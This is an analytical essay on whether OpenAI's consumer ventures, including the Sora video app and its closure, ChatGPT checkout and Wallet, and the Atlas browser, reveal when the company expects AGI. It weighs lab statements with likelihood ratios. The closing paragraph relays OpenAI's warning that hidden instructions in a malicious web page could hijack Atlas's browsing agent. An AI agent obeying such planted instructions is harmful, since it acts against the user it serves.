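# Advertising, shopping and consumer products at AI labs as evidence about when they expect AGI

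## The argument and what the labs had said about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, though researchers disagree about what qualifies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its stated mission is to make sure that such systems benefit all of humanity, and it intends to build them itself if it can.

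In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI also went into several businesses with no obvious connection to that mission. It launched a checkout inside ChatGPT, an app called Sora with a feed of AI-generated video, a web browser called Atlas, and advertising, and it began work on a hardware device. During much of this period its leaders were saying that AGI, or something beyond it, was close. Some critics concluded from the products that the leaders did not believe this, and others concluded that AGI is a long way off.

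The dispute is about timelines, meaning estimates of when AGI will arrive. Here, a "short" timeline is about three years or less, and a "long" one is ten years or more.

### What the labs said in 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his January 2025 blog post *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim past it, at superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability (Altman, 2025). He gave no date for AGI. The closest he came was a prediction that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" during 2025. Some fans took teasers from OpenAI employees as a sign that the company already had AGI, and later that month Altman told them to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025).

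Anthropic, the rival lab behind the Claude models, did give a date. On March 6, 2025 Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan, and in announcing them the company wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The phrase does much the same job as AGI. Anthropic listed four properties that a powerful AI system would have:

- intellectual ability at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
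- the use of every interface open to a person who works at a computer
- the ability to reason through a complex task for hours, days or weeks
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

This is a demanding standard with a near date, and it is the hardest of that year's statements to reconcile with a long timeline.

In June, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that he expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights, and that robots might follow in 2027. Fortune (2025) quoted the blunter part of the post, where he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence.

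On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) presented its research goals and product plans in a single livestream. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said superintelligence might be less than a decade away. He also said OpenAI's internal goals were to have AI "research interns" by September 2026 that could meaningfully speed up its own researchers, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could deliver larger projects by itself. Altman added that these dates could be totally wrong and that OpenAI had missed goals badly before.

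A few minutes earlier Altman had shown a diagram of the company, with chips and data centers at the bottom and the AI models above them. Above the models were the Atlas browser, devices due "in the next few years", and the apps, ChatGPT and Sora. The same audience therefore heard, within the hour, that OpenAI hoped to automate its own researchers in under two and a half years and that it was building a browser and devices. The first audience question Altman took was about Sora and possible ads in ChatGPT, though the person asking was worried about addiction and trust rather than about timelines.

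Somebody else asked when AGI would happen. Pachocki answered that people would look back on these years as the transition. Altman said that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that a dated goal for an automated researcher was more useful, an answer that TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* also quoted. His complaint is fair, since AGI has no universally accepted definition, as TIME had pointed out in January. But setting the term aside also makes it harder to tell when OpenAI expects AGI.

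OpenAI's statements are looser than its critics tend to assume. An automated researcher by March 2028 would fit a short timeline, but a system can do AI research without outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and "less than a decade" to superintelligence leaves room for years of ordinary business. A company with these expectations could launch a browser in 2025 without contradicting itself. Anthropic's statement left much less room for ordinary business, but Anthropic did not launch the video feed.

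The nearer of OpenAI's two dates has now passed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that the company reached the intern goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) highlighted the report's finding that by mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organization. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI kept March 2028 as the date for the full researcher.

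OpenAI met this goal after a year of launching consumer products. That is some reason to doubt that the products slowed its research much, although nobody can observe how far the research would have got without them.

### The argument, step by step

Critics rarely write the argument out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. A company that expected AGI within a few years would put its scarce resources into reaching it.
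2. Video feeds, shopping, browsers, advertising and gadgets do not help anyone reach AGI.
3. OpenAI is putting scarce resources into these products.
4. So OpenAI does not expect AGI within a few years.

That is a conclusion about what some people in San Francisco believe. Readers usually want a conclusion about the world, and for that the argument has to continue:

5. OpenAI is in a good position to know how near AGI is.
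6. So AGI is probably not near.

The idea that a company would concentrate its resources is plausible if those resources are fixed. Skilled researchers, management attention and compute (the computing power a lab uses to train models, research them and run them for users) are all scarce, and a product can divert them from work on stronger models. But OpenAI's budget is not fixed. In the livestream, Altman said the company had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of data center capacity, costing about $1.4 trillion over many years, and that revenue would eventually have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He expected consumer products, including devices, to supply a good part of that revenue. If revenue pays for compute and more compute produces better models, an advertising business can help a company reach AGI even if it contributes no research ideas.

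This is the usual reply on OpenAI's behalf. A more cynical reply is that consumer growth plans attract investors, so a company that needs to raise money will make them regardless of what it believes about AGI.

Another difficulty with the claim that the products do not help is that OpenAI's leaders have changed their picture of what AGI is for. Altman said in the livestream that in the early days they imagined an "oracular thing in the sky". Now they want to give people tools, leading up to a "personal AGI" that a user can take anywhere, and a browser or a device is a way to deliver it. A skeptic could reply that the goal became more modest because the technology disappointed. The skeptic could also cite *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), in which heise online interpreted the new company principles Altman published in April 2026 as a turn from the future toward the present. The change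 fits both explanations about equally well, so it does little to settle which is true.

The inference from OpenAI's expectations to the real date of AGI gets the least attention, and it is weak. The case for it is that a lab sees its own models before the public does. When Altman asked Pachocki about the size of this lead in the livestream, Pachocki said he expected rapid progress over the following months and year, but that OpenAI had not been withholding anything "extremely crazy". If that was right, an outsider using the public models in late 2025 was missing some months of evidence, perhaps a year. Insiders also have some advantage from knowing which research ideas are working.

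However, OpenAI has a poor record of predicting its own future. In *Reflections*, Altman admitted that the founders had no idea they would have to build a product company or would need so much capital. The success of ChatGPT surprised them too. They may not be much better than anyone else at predicting when AGI will arrive. OpenAI could also be right about its own prospects while another lab builds AGI first.

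It is coherent to discount what executives say publicly about AGI while trusting what they privately think. They have a commercial motive to talk AGI up in public, but that motive has less influence on how they spend the company's money, so spending is better evidence of what they believe. Those beliefs can still be mistaken, even if sincere.

### Where the argument comes from

The observation about products predates Sora. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, described OpenAI as turning from a research lab focused on a speculative future into something like a regular product company. They complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had neglected products for too long. OpenAI took six months after launching ChatGPT to release an iPhone app, and eight to release one for Android. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed this to a misunderstanding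 of the market, because developers had seen impressive demonstrations and underestimated how far they were from a reliable product.

They reached a different conclusion from later critics and, as the title shows, welcomed the change. They expected AI to take a decade or more to transform the economy, but they based this on five obstacles that any consumer product has to overcome, rather than on the labs' behavior: cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface. An assistant that books the right destination nine times out of ten is capable in some sense, but nobody will trust it with a holiday. Even after companies solve such problems, organizations have to fit the tools into their work and train people to use them.

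If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this, the later argument is weaker. A lab that expects AGI soon has good reason to start building products early if turning a capable model into something useful takes years of product work, so the fact that it is building them is weak evidence about when it expects AGI.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, published the clearest version of the argument in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* in October 2025, shortly after the Sora app came out. He noted that Altman had recently compared the release of GPT-5 to the first atomic bomb test, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about AI automating half of white-collar jobs. Newport argued that a company that still believed its technology was about to run large parts of the economy would not be chasing quick money from ads next to fake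 videos of historical figures wrestling, or considering erotica for adult ChatGPT users, as Altman had just done.

By "still", Newport means that OpenAI's leaders once held these expectations and lost them when they found that what they had built was "very cool and powerful" but could not remake the world all at once. The dates fit poorly with a sudden loss of faith in the autumn of 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor saw OpenAI turning into a product company in 2024, before Altman's boldest statements, and in January 2025 Altman wrote about having had to build a product company in the same post that expressed confidence about AGI. The product work and the talk of AGI grew at the same time, which could mean that the company never believed its own talk or that it saw no conflict between the two.

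Newport was also unsure whether Sora could make money, because generating video is expensive. The $20-a-month plan allowed up to 50 low-resolution videos a month, whereas TikTok is cheap enough to run that it can stay free and pay its creators. One reader called Sora a desperate cash grab that would never turn a profit, and another asked how it could be both. This matters because a product that loses money needs a different explanation from one that pays for research. The ads were still a prediction in October 2025, since OpenAI did not announce its advertising test until January 2026.

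That announcement prompted the best-known version of the argument, which came from Demis Hassabis, who runs a competing AI lab, Google DeepMind. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Hassabis on stage at Davos that month and published the conversation on January 29 as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Kantrowitz repeated a joke from social media that people whose business model is advertising are nowhere close to AGI. "I think those are tells," Hassabis said, and then, of Altman and others who claim that AGI is around the corner, "why would you bother with ads then?"

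Hassabis called this a reasonable question to ask, which is milder than Newport's verdict. The answer also depends on the definition of AGI. Hassabis had just told Kantrowitz that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain", and had defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the ability to devise a theory like general relativity or found a new genre of art. He would also include physical skill. Altman could expect AGI in OpenAI's sense within three years and still agree with Hassabis that AGI in this stricter sense will take longer.

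Hassabis also had a stake in the answer, because Google's assistant, Gemini, competes with ChatGPT and Google already sells ads in its search engine. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, the fuller text of the interview, Kantrowitz brought up a report that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini during 2026. Hassabis replied that there were no current plans.

Hassabis made other comments about ads that week besides his point about AGI. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*, he saw "nothing wrong with ads" in themselves, since they had funded much of the consumer internet, and worried mainly about how they would affect users' trust in an assistant. He also told Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources, that he was surprised OpenAI had moved "so early". He then offered Heath an explanation, which Firstpost quoted: "Maybe they feel they need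 to make more revenue." A need for revenue would explain the ads without assuming anything about OpenAI's view of AGI.

In the Kantrowitz interview, Hassabis gave an answer that also works as an objection to part of the case against Sora. Asked how an image generator could be a step toward AGI, he turned to video generators and argued that a model able to produce realistic scenes has learned something about how objects and liquids behave, which an AGI would need to know to plan in the real world. If so, the model behind a video app may be AGI research even if the app is not.

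### Reading beliefs from behavior

Newport and Hassabis are both looking for what might be called a revealed belief, one that an observer infers from how a company uses its money, staff and compute rather than from what its leaders say. This method is attractive because a company can publish a blog post about superintelligence without giving anything up, whereas the engineers it assigns to a browser could have been working on something else.

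The argument's weakness is that one action can fit several beliefs. People who buy fire insurance do not expect their house to burn down. Similarly, a company that thought AGI more likely than not within three years would still need a way to pay its bills if it was wrong.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an action, such as launching a browser, favors one timeline over another. It is the estimated probability that a company would launch the browser if it had a short timeline, divided by the estimated probability if it had a long one. A ratio of one means the launch carries no information about the timeline, because the company would have been equally likely to do it either way. A ratio above one favors the short timeline, and a ratio below one favors the long timeline, more strongly the closer it is to zero.

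Critics mostly address only half of this calculation. They say that a company close to AGI would never launch such a product, but not how likely a company with a long timeline would be to launch it. If hardly any AI lab would release an app like Sora, whatever its timeline, the release would be surprising on both views, and an observer could infer nothing about timelines from the surprise alone. The comparison also leaves out timelines between three and ten years, where Hassabis's own estimate lies, so evidence against a short timeline is not necessarily evidence for a long one.

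Three questions help to estimate the ratio for any particular product.

1. When does it pay back? Payback time is how long after the spending a product has returned more than it cost. If a company expects AGI to upend the economy in 2028, profits in 2032 should matter little to it, while cash next year can buy compute for the final stretch. A product that takes many years to pay back is therefore better evidence of a long timeline than one that earns money at once.

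2. What does it divert? A checkout may need mostly payments engineers and deals with shops, and few of those people would otherwise be training models. A video app uses a great deal of compute, which research could use as well. A company that starved its research to run a consumer product would be showing something about its priorities. If it hired new people with new money, it would be showing much less.

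3. Would a company with a short timeline do it anyway? It might want the revenue, a hedge in case its forecast is wrong, a story for investors, or a way to put its later systems in front of a billion people. Where a motive like these is strong enough, the ratio stays close to one, however frivolous the product looks.

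## The Sora video app and the March 2026 cutback

OpenAI released the Sora app on September 30, 2025 and closed it on April 26, 2026. Critics took the launch as a sign that the company did not expect AGI soon, but by the same reasoning the closure should be a sign that OpenAI does expect it soon.

### The app and its reception

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here*, introduced a model and an app. The model, Sora 2, turned a written description into a short video with matching sound. The iPhone app let people make these videos, rework other people's and scroll through a feed of the results. After making one short recording of their face and voice, users could appear in any scene and let friends use their likeness.

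At first the app was invitation-only and worked only in the United States and Canada. It was free, with limits that OpenAI called generous but that depended on available compute. OpenAI wrote that its only plan for making money was to let people pay for extra videos when demand exceeded compute. It also wrote that it was not trying to maximize time spent in the feed, which is unusual for a company seeking advertising revenue.

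The copyright terms were more aggressive. Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies* reports that OpenAI told studios the week before the release that they would have to opt out to keep their characters out of the app. Within days of the launch, Altman moved the policy toward asking permission first.

Meta had launched a competing feed of AI videos, Vibes, a week earlier (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'*).

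Sora was a hit at first. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* reported that it was the third most downloaded app in Apple's US store within days, with about 164,000 downloads in its first two days by outside estimates. It passed a million downloads in less than five days. Ben Thompson had thought it was a parlor trick, but he reversed himself completely in *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, published in his business newsletter Stratechery. He had assumed that most people only want to watch videos, but many loved making them once it took no skill.

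The objection that OpenAI was betraying its mission came up at once. Platformer collected examples, including a post on X that set Altman's recent talk of needing trillions of dollars and 10 gigawatts to cure cancer against the launch of "AI slop videos". (Slop is the usual word for low-grade AI content.)

### Altman's reasons

Altman replied to that post that OpenAI did "mostly need the capital for build AI that can do science" and was "focused on AGI with almost all of our research effort". He added that it was also nice to show people new technology, make them smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". Mezha's *Sam Altman explained OpenAI's need for investment and responded to criticism* reports that he also compared the complaints to those of 2022, when people asked who needed ChatGPT and where the AGI was.

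The claim about research effort covers only researchers. It leaves out the engineers who built the app, the managers who ran it and the chips that generated the videos, so it could be true even if a large share of the company worked on something else. The comparison with ChatGPT has some merit, since few people in 2022 would have guessed that a chatbot would finance the company, but it relies on an unusual case, because most products don't exceed expectations as ChatGPT did.

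He gave a fuller defense soon after the launch in an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. Asked which of OpenAI's bets led toward AGI and which were hedges, he conceded that Sora did not look relevant to AGI, but he bet that "really great world models" would matter more to AGI than people think. A world model is an AI system that predicts how a physical scene will develop, and a good video generator needs something like one.

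His second reason was that society has to adjust to AI as it develops. He expected that anyone would very soon be able to fake a video of anyone else, and he thought people should experience this before it became widespread. He also thought there had to be some fun along the way. He said Sora would use only a small part of OpenAI's compute. When chips were scarce, OpenAI almost always prioritized research over products, although research would "temporarily sacrifice some GPUs" (the chips that run AI models) when a new feature went viral.

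A company that expects AGI soon would have a stronger reason to release products to prepare society than one that expects it later, because society would have less time to adjust. But nobody can check whether a company is acting for this reason, and it would justify releasing almost anything.

Altman also said in the interview that AGI would "go whooshing by" and that the world would change less than one would think it should. Someone who expects people to keep sharing jokes with their friends after AGI arrives has no reason to stop building apps for them, however short his timeline. The critics assume instead that AGI would make a video app pointless. Altman may therefore mean a less dramatic event by "AGI" than his critics do.

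### What Sora earned and cost

Altman's defense on X was partly about money, and Sora failed on that point. He more or less admitted the problem within weeks. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he told Thompson that over 30 percent of active users in the first few days were making videos, whereas the old rule of thumb for online platforms is about 1 percent. Many of them were making jokes to send to three friends, and for that use "there is no ad model that can support the cost". He said some people would have to pay for each video.

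Bill Peebles, who led Sora, called the economics "completely unsustainable" in an October 30 post quoted in Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*. Users could then make 30 free videos a day, and The Decoder's *OpenAI moves Sora to paid model, discovers concept of paying for content* reported his warning that OpenAI would eventually have to cut the allowance or run out of chips. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, in the newsletter The Batch, puts the free allowance at about five ten-second videos a day and notes that most of Sora's revenue came from subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans. Many of those subscribers would presumably have paid for ChatGPT anyway, so that revenue is hard to credit to Sora.

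A widely repeated figure for Sora's losses, $15 million a day, comes from a Forbes estimate based on rough assumptions. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, estimated that a ten-second clip cost about $1.30. According to Windows Central, this assumes 40 minutes of GPU time per clip at a rental price of just under $2 an hour. Forbes then combined the cost per clip with a guess at how many clips people made, starting from an estimated 4.5 million users.

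The total is almost certainly too high. $15 million a day would pay for about 11.5 million clips at $1.30 each. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Sora peaked at about a million daily users. If around a third of them made videos, as Altman said, each would have had to make about 35 a day, more than the free allowance.

The Journal's own figure is better. Kotaku quotes its report that Sora was "losing roughly a million dollars a day", and that daily users fell from a peak of one million to under 500,000. The loss figure comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear which months it covers. But at Mathivanan's price, a million dollars a day would pay for about 770,000 clips, a believable number for an app of that size.

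A loss of a million dollars a day comes to $365 million a year. That is large for a video app but small for OpenAI, which had just announced a $110 billion investment, about 300 times as much. The loss looks more serious when measured in chips, because a million dollars a day would rent about 21,000 GPUs around the clock at $2 an hour each. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that all the leading AI companies were short of computing power for both research and products, so OpenAI could not easily buy more.

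Sora used compute and brought in little money, so the usual defense of OpenAI's products, that their revenue pays for the compute AGI requires, does not work for it. These figures are consistent with Altman's claim that the app took only a small share of compute. His claim that research came first is harder to judge, because he made an exception for viral features, and Sora went viral. Researchers may well have given up chips to it in October 2025, but nobody outside the company knows how many or for how long.

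### Whether the video model was AGI research

Sora is easier to justify as research than as a business. In the launch announcement, OpenAI described video models as a step toward "general-purpose simulation" and robots that can act in the physical world. It gave the example of a missed basketball shot, which earlier models would turn into a basket because the user had asked for one, while Sora 2 let the ball bounce off the backboard. This is a real advance if it holds up generally, and it supports what Hassabis said about video generators.

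Six months later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a rather different account. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked him why the company had given up on video generation. Brockman said that the Sora models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, the language models behind ChatGPT, and that OpenAI did not have the compute to pursue both. He said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the long-debated question of how far text models could go, and that the models would go all the way to AGI.

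That is hard to reconcile with Altman's bet on world models. Either OpenAI changed its mind between October and March, or Sora's research value had been something of an afterthought. OpenAI kept the Sora research team and moved it to world simulation for robotics, which it would not have done if it thought the research was worthless. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, summarizing the Journal, reports that OpenAI canceled all its training runs for new video models.

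The research did not need the app, and OpenAI is now continuing the research without one. The app might have supplied useful data on what people asked for and where the videos went wrong, but Altman did not cite this as a reason for having it.

Brockman also said OpenAI would keep investing in image generation inside ChatGPT, which is very popular and about as frivolous as video. He explained that the image generator runs on the GPT architecture, so work on one helps the other. This suggests that OpenAI was judging products by how much they diverted from work on its main models, and that how serious they looked mattered little.

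### The closure and the "side quests"

OpenAI announced on March 24 that it was shutting Sora down. Seven weeks earlier, Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, had said on Alex Heath's podcast that Sora was "really nailing creation" (Heath, 2026, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*). TechInformed lists new features for developers on March 12 and a video editor on March 19, and OpenAI updated Sora's content policies on March 23.

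By then Simo had told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI would concentrate on coding and business users, according to the Journal's account, which PYMNTS relays in *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. Siegler's *OpenAI's Odyssey* quotes her as saying, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests."

OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26 as the last day for the app and website, and September 24 for the service that let other companies build on the model. The closure also ended a deal with Disney, which in December had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Axios' source said that no money had changed hands. On the day it announced the closure, OpenAI also stopped handling purchases inside ChatGPT, but it continued to test advertising.

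Heath attributed the cutback to Sora's demand for chips. Generating video takes a great many of them, and OpenAI couldn't use those chips for Codex, its coding agent, or for its business products. The Journal gave a similar explanation. According to Tangermann's summary in *Slopped Out*, it reported that OpenAI wanted compute for coding and business products based on its next model, code-named Spud, and that neither the bills nor the copyright lawsuits drove the decision. The same day, Altman handed oversight of safety and security to colleagues so that he could spend more time raising money and building data centers.

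Despite the order against side quests, OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show, about a week after the closure, in a deal that Simo herself led. Palazzolo, who reported on it for The Information, called it an unconventional move for an executive trying to stamp out distractions. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported the next day that Simo was going on medical leave. Because a talk show needs no GPUs, the purchase is more consistent with a shortage of chips than with a decision to focus only on AGI.

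Newport's essay had also criticized OpenAI because Altman was considering allowing erotica for adult ChatGPT users. An adult mode is weaker evidence about OpenAI's timelines than Sora, because it mainly changes what an existing text model may write and for whom, which takes few extra chips and little of researchers' time. The main harm would be to OpenAI's reputation, and the company could decide whether to launch the mode on that basis alone, whatever it thought about AGI.

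### What OpenAI said about the refocus

Altman gave his reasons for the closure in his first interview after it, with the podcast Mostly Human. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* quotes the interview at length. He said OpenAI had realized a few times that something important was about to work so well that it had to stop other projects. For GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT, it had shut down a robotics program that was going well, and he said the same thing was happening again. Three or six months earlier, he had not expected to be at a point where "something very big and important is about to happen". He said OpenAI needed to put its compute into the next generation of "automated researchers and companies".

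Brockman told Kantrowitz much the same thing in more detail. He denied that OpenAI was leaving consumers for businesses. He said the company had ranked everything it might do and put a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems on its own at the top, but didn't have enough compute even for those two. He put OpenAI "70-80%" of the way to AGI by his own definition and expected it to get there within the next couple of years, though he said the AGI's abilities would still be uneven.

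He also said the change came with the models released around December 2025, when AI went from doing about 20 percent of a person's tasks to about 80 percent. These numbers are loose, and his own company sells the models, but the date he gave falls between Sora's launch and its closure.

### Which way the closure counts

Anyone who thought in January 2026 that each further month of Sora would be more evidence of a long timeline has to count its closure as evidence of a short one. The chance that a company keeps a video app running and the chance that it closes it add up to one, so if a company with a short timeline is less likely than others to keep the app, it must be more likely to close it.

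Closing Sora is only weak evidence that a company has short timelines. The app had lost half of its users and was losing money every day, and most companies would close such an app whatever they believed about AGI. Suppose 90 percent of companies with short timelines would have closed it, and 80 percent of those with long timelines. The likelihood ratio for closing is then 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, which is barely evidence. The ratio for keeping it would have been 0.1 divided by 0.2, or one half. Only the exact numbers are invented, and an observer should still learn rather more when a company keeps a failing product than when it drops one.

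A critic can therefore reasonably say that the closure proves very little, but to be consistent they have to say the same about the launch. OpenAI had an impressive new video model, and Meta had released a similar product a week earlier. Plenty of companies in that position would have released an app to see what happened, including some that expected AGI in three years.

How long OpenAI waited is more informative than either decision alone. OpenAI had imagined Sora as the start of a new kind of social network, and social networks usually take years to become profitable, but it gave up after six months. If it had expected AGI to be ten years off, it could have cut the free allowance, charged for videos and given the app more time. Giving up so soon suggests that OpenAI did not think it could wait longer, although the reason might have been a shortage of chips or impatient investors rather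 than a belief that AGI was near.

The critics could also have been right in October and wrong by March. If Altman and Brockman are telling the truth, OpenAI came to expect AGI sooner in the months between. The launch and the closure would then be evidence about what the company believed at two different times, so they would not cancel out, and the closure would be the better evidence of what OpenAI has believed since. The problem with this reading is that Altman was publicly confident well before December. In January 2025, nine months before he launched the app, he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

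His explanation is also the most flattering one. Investors would much rather hear that OpenAI stopped because something enormous is about to happen than because people lost interest in Sora and it was very expensive. What OpenAI did with the chips is better evidence than his explanation.

One alternative explanation for the cutback is competition from Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding tools and was winning business customers with them. Heath reported that OpenAI employees were under tremendous pressure to catch up. Brockman conceded that OpenAI had fallen behind in making its models work on messy, real-world code, although he said it had since closed the gap. A company that is losing customers to a more focused rival has good reason to drop a video app, whatever it expects about AGI.

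Another possible explanation is a stock market listing, which the Journal thought might come as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* argued that the expensive, unprofitable products were bound to be cut first, and that closing Sora also removed a category of copyright and safety risk before a listing. This is analysis rather than reporting from inside the company, and the Journal's sources played down the legal risk. Still, a listing would explain why OpenAI kept advertising, which promised revenue that investors would want to see, but dropped Sora and checkout. The AGI explanation does not account for that difference.

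Competition from Anthropic is the better supported of the two explanations, since reporters, employees and Brockman all describe it. But it is very hard for outsiders to distinguish from Altman's explanation, because OpenAI moved the compute from video to coding agents. Business customers were buying coding agents from Anthropic, and a lab would also build them if it wanted AI to take over its own research.

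## Shopping in ChatGPT and the Atlas browser

OpenAI has a more direct defense for its checkout and web browser than it had for Sora. An AI that does people's work for them will have to use websites and pay for things, so a company trying to build one might want a browser and a payment system even if it expected AGI soon.

### How the checkout worked

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Ben Thompson told Altman that a company serving billions of users would have to sell advertising. Altman said he hoped not, and that he would be much more excited to try charging a commission. Many people were already using Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long web searches, to decide what to buy, and OpenAI could charge "like a 2% affiliate fee" when they bought something it had found. He said OpenAI would never take money to change a product's placement.

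OpenAI launched something close to this, Instant Checkout, on September 29, 2025, the day before Sora. Americans could buy from US sellers on Etsy without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI promised that over a million merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online stores, would follow soon. As described in OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) and by its payments partner, Stripe, a purchase went like this:

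1. The user asked for, say, running shoes under $100, and ChatGPT listed products from across the web.
2. If the seller supported Instant Checkout, the user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, the address and the payment details.
3. Stripe issued a token, a stand-in for the user's card that worked only for that seller and that total.
4. ChatGPT sent the order and the token to the seller's computers. The seller accepted or declined the order, took the payment, shipped the goods and handled any returns.

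OpenAI neither sold the goods nor processed the payment. It charged the seller a fee on each completed purchase, and described that fee only as small. In January 2026 a Shopify spokesperson put the fee for Shopify merchants at 4 percent, on top of Shopify's own charges, according to The Information, as cited in PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. That is twice what Altman had suggested, but OpenAI would still have needed $25 billion of sales to collect $1 billion in fees. Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026) noted that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were not yet charging merchants anything.

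OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, a practice close to the paid placement Altman had ruled out.

### Why OpenAI stopped handling purchases

OpenAI kept expanding the service that autumn, making deals with Walmart in October and Target in November (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). On November 24 it added a shopping assistant for requests like "Find the quietest cordless stick vacuum for a small apartment" (OpenAI, *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT*, 2025). The assistant asks what the user needs, searches the web and writes a buyer's guide. OpenAI planned to let people buy from the guide through Instant Checkout later. That week, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects to Have 220 Million Paid Subscribers by 2030* relayed a report that OpenAI expected about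 a fifth of its revenue to come from new shopping and advertising products.

By early March 2026, OpenAI's staff had noticed that people used ChatGPT to choose products but bought them elsewhere, according to reporting summarized in Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026). Several people involved with Instant Checkout told reporters that it did not drive sales. OpenAI had promised a million sellers, but five months later, on March 3, Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen of Shopify's merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

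OpenAI gave its own explanation on March 24, the day it announced Sora's closure. It wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough for merchants. Merchants would use their own checkouts from then on, and OpenAI would concentrate on helping people find products. OpenAI may well be right about the merchants, but it didn't mention the lack of buyers.

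Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the removal of Instant Checkout to March 4, before Simo told staff to drop the "side quests". If that date is right, OpenAI probably removed the checkout because it had failed, not to free up compute, and the checkout used hardly any compute anyway. Its removal therefore has less to do with AGI than the end of Sora does.

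In late 2026 ChatGPT still helps people choose products, with pictures, prices and side-by-side comparisons. Shoppers usually pay on the merchant's own site, or through an app inside ChatGPT such as Walmart's. But on November 13 OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, pay for things. In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, Constantin (2026) explains that the agent fills a cart, the user checks the items and the total and approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and the card network issues a token that hides the real card from both the agent and the merchant. Only US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan can use it so far, and OpenAI is taking no commission for now.

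Instant Checkout and Wallet both let people buy things through ChatGPT, but Instant Checkout sent orders to merchants who had signed up for it, whereas Wallet is for an agent that shops on the merchant's website much as a person would. OpenAI expects that users will eventually set a spending limit and let the agent buy without asking. Some businesses don't want agents like this. Steele (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that United Airlines had announced restrictions on agents that same week, and that Amazon had blocked Meta's shopping assistant a month earlier.

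### The Atlas browser

Atlas came out for Mac on October 21, 2025. It was an ordinary web browser with a side panel for ChatGPT, which could see the page the user was looking at. With the user's permission, Atlas also kept "browser memories", notes on what the user had been reading that ChatGPT could use later.

Atlas's most ambitious feature was agent mode, which let ChatGPT open tabs and click through websites itself for paying subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a user planning a dinner party, who supplies a recipe and has the agent find a grocery store, fill the cart and order the ingredients. OpenAI warned that the agent might make mistakes on complex tasks, that hidden instructions in a malicious web page could take it over, and that the safeguards would not stop every such attack.

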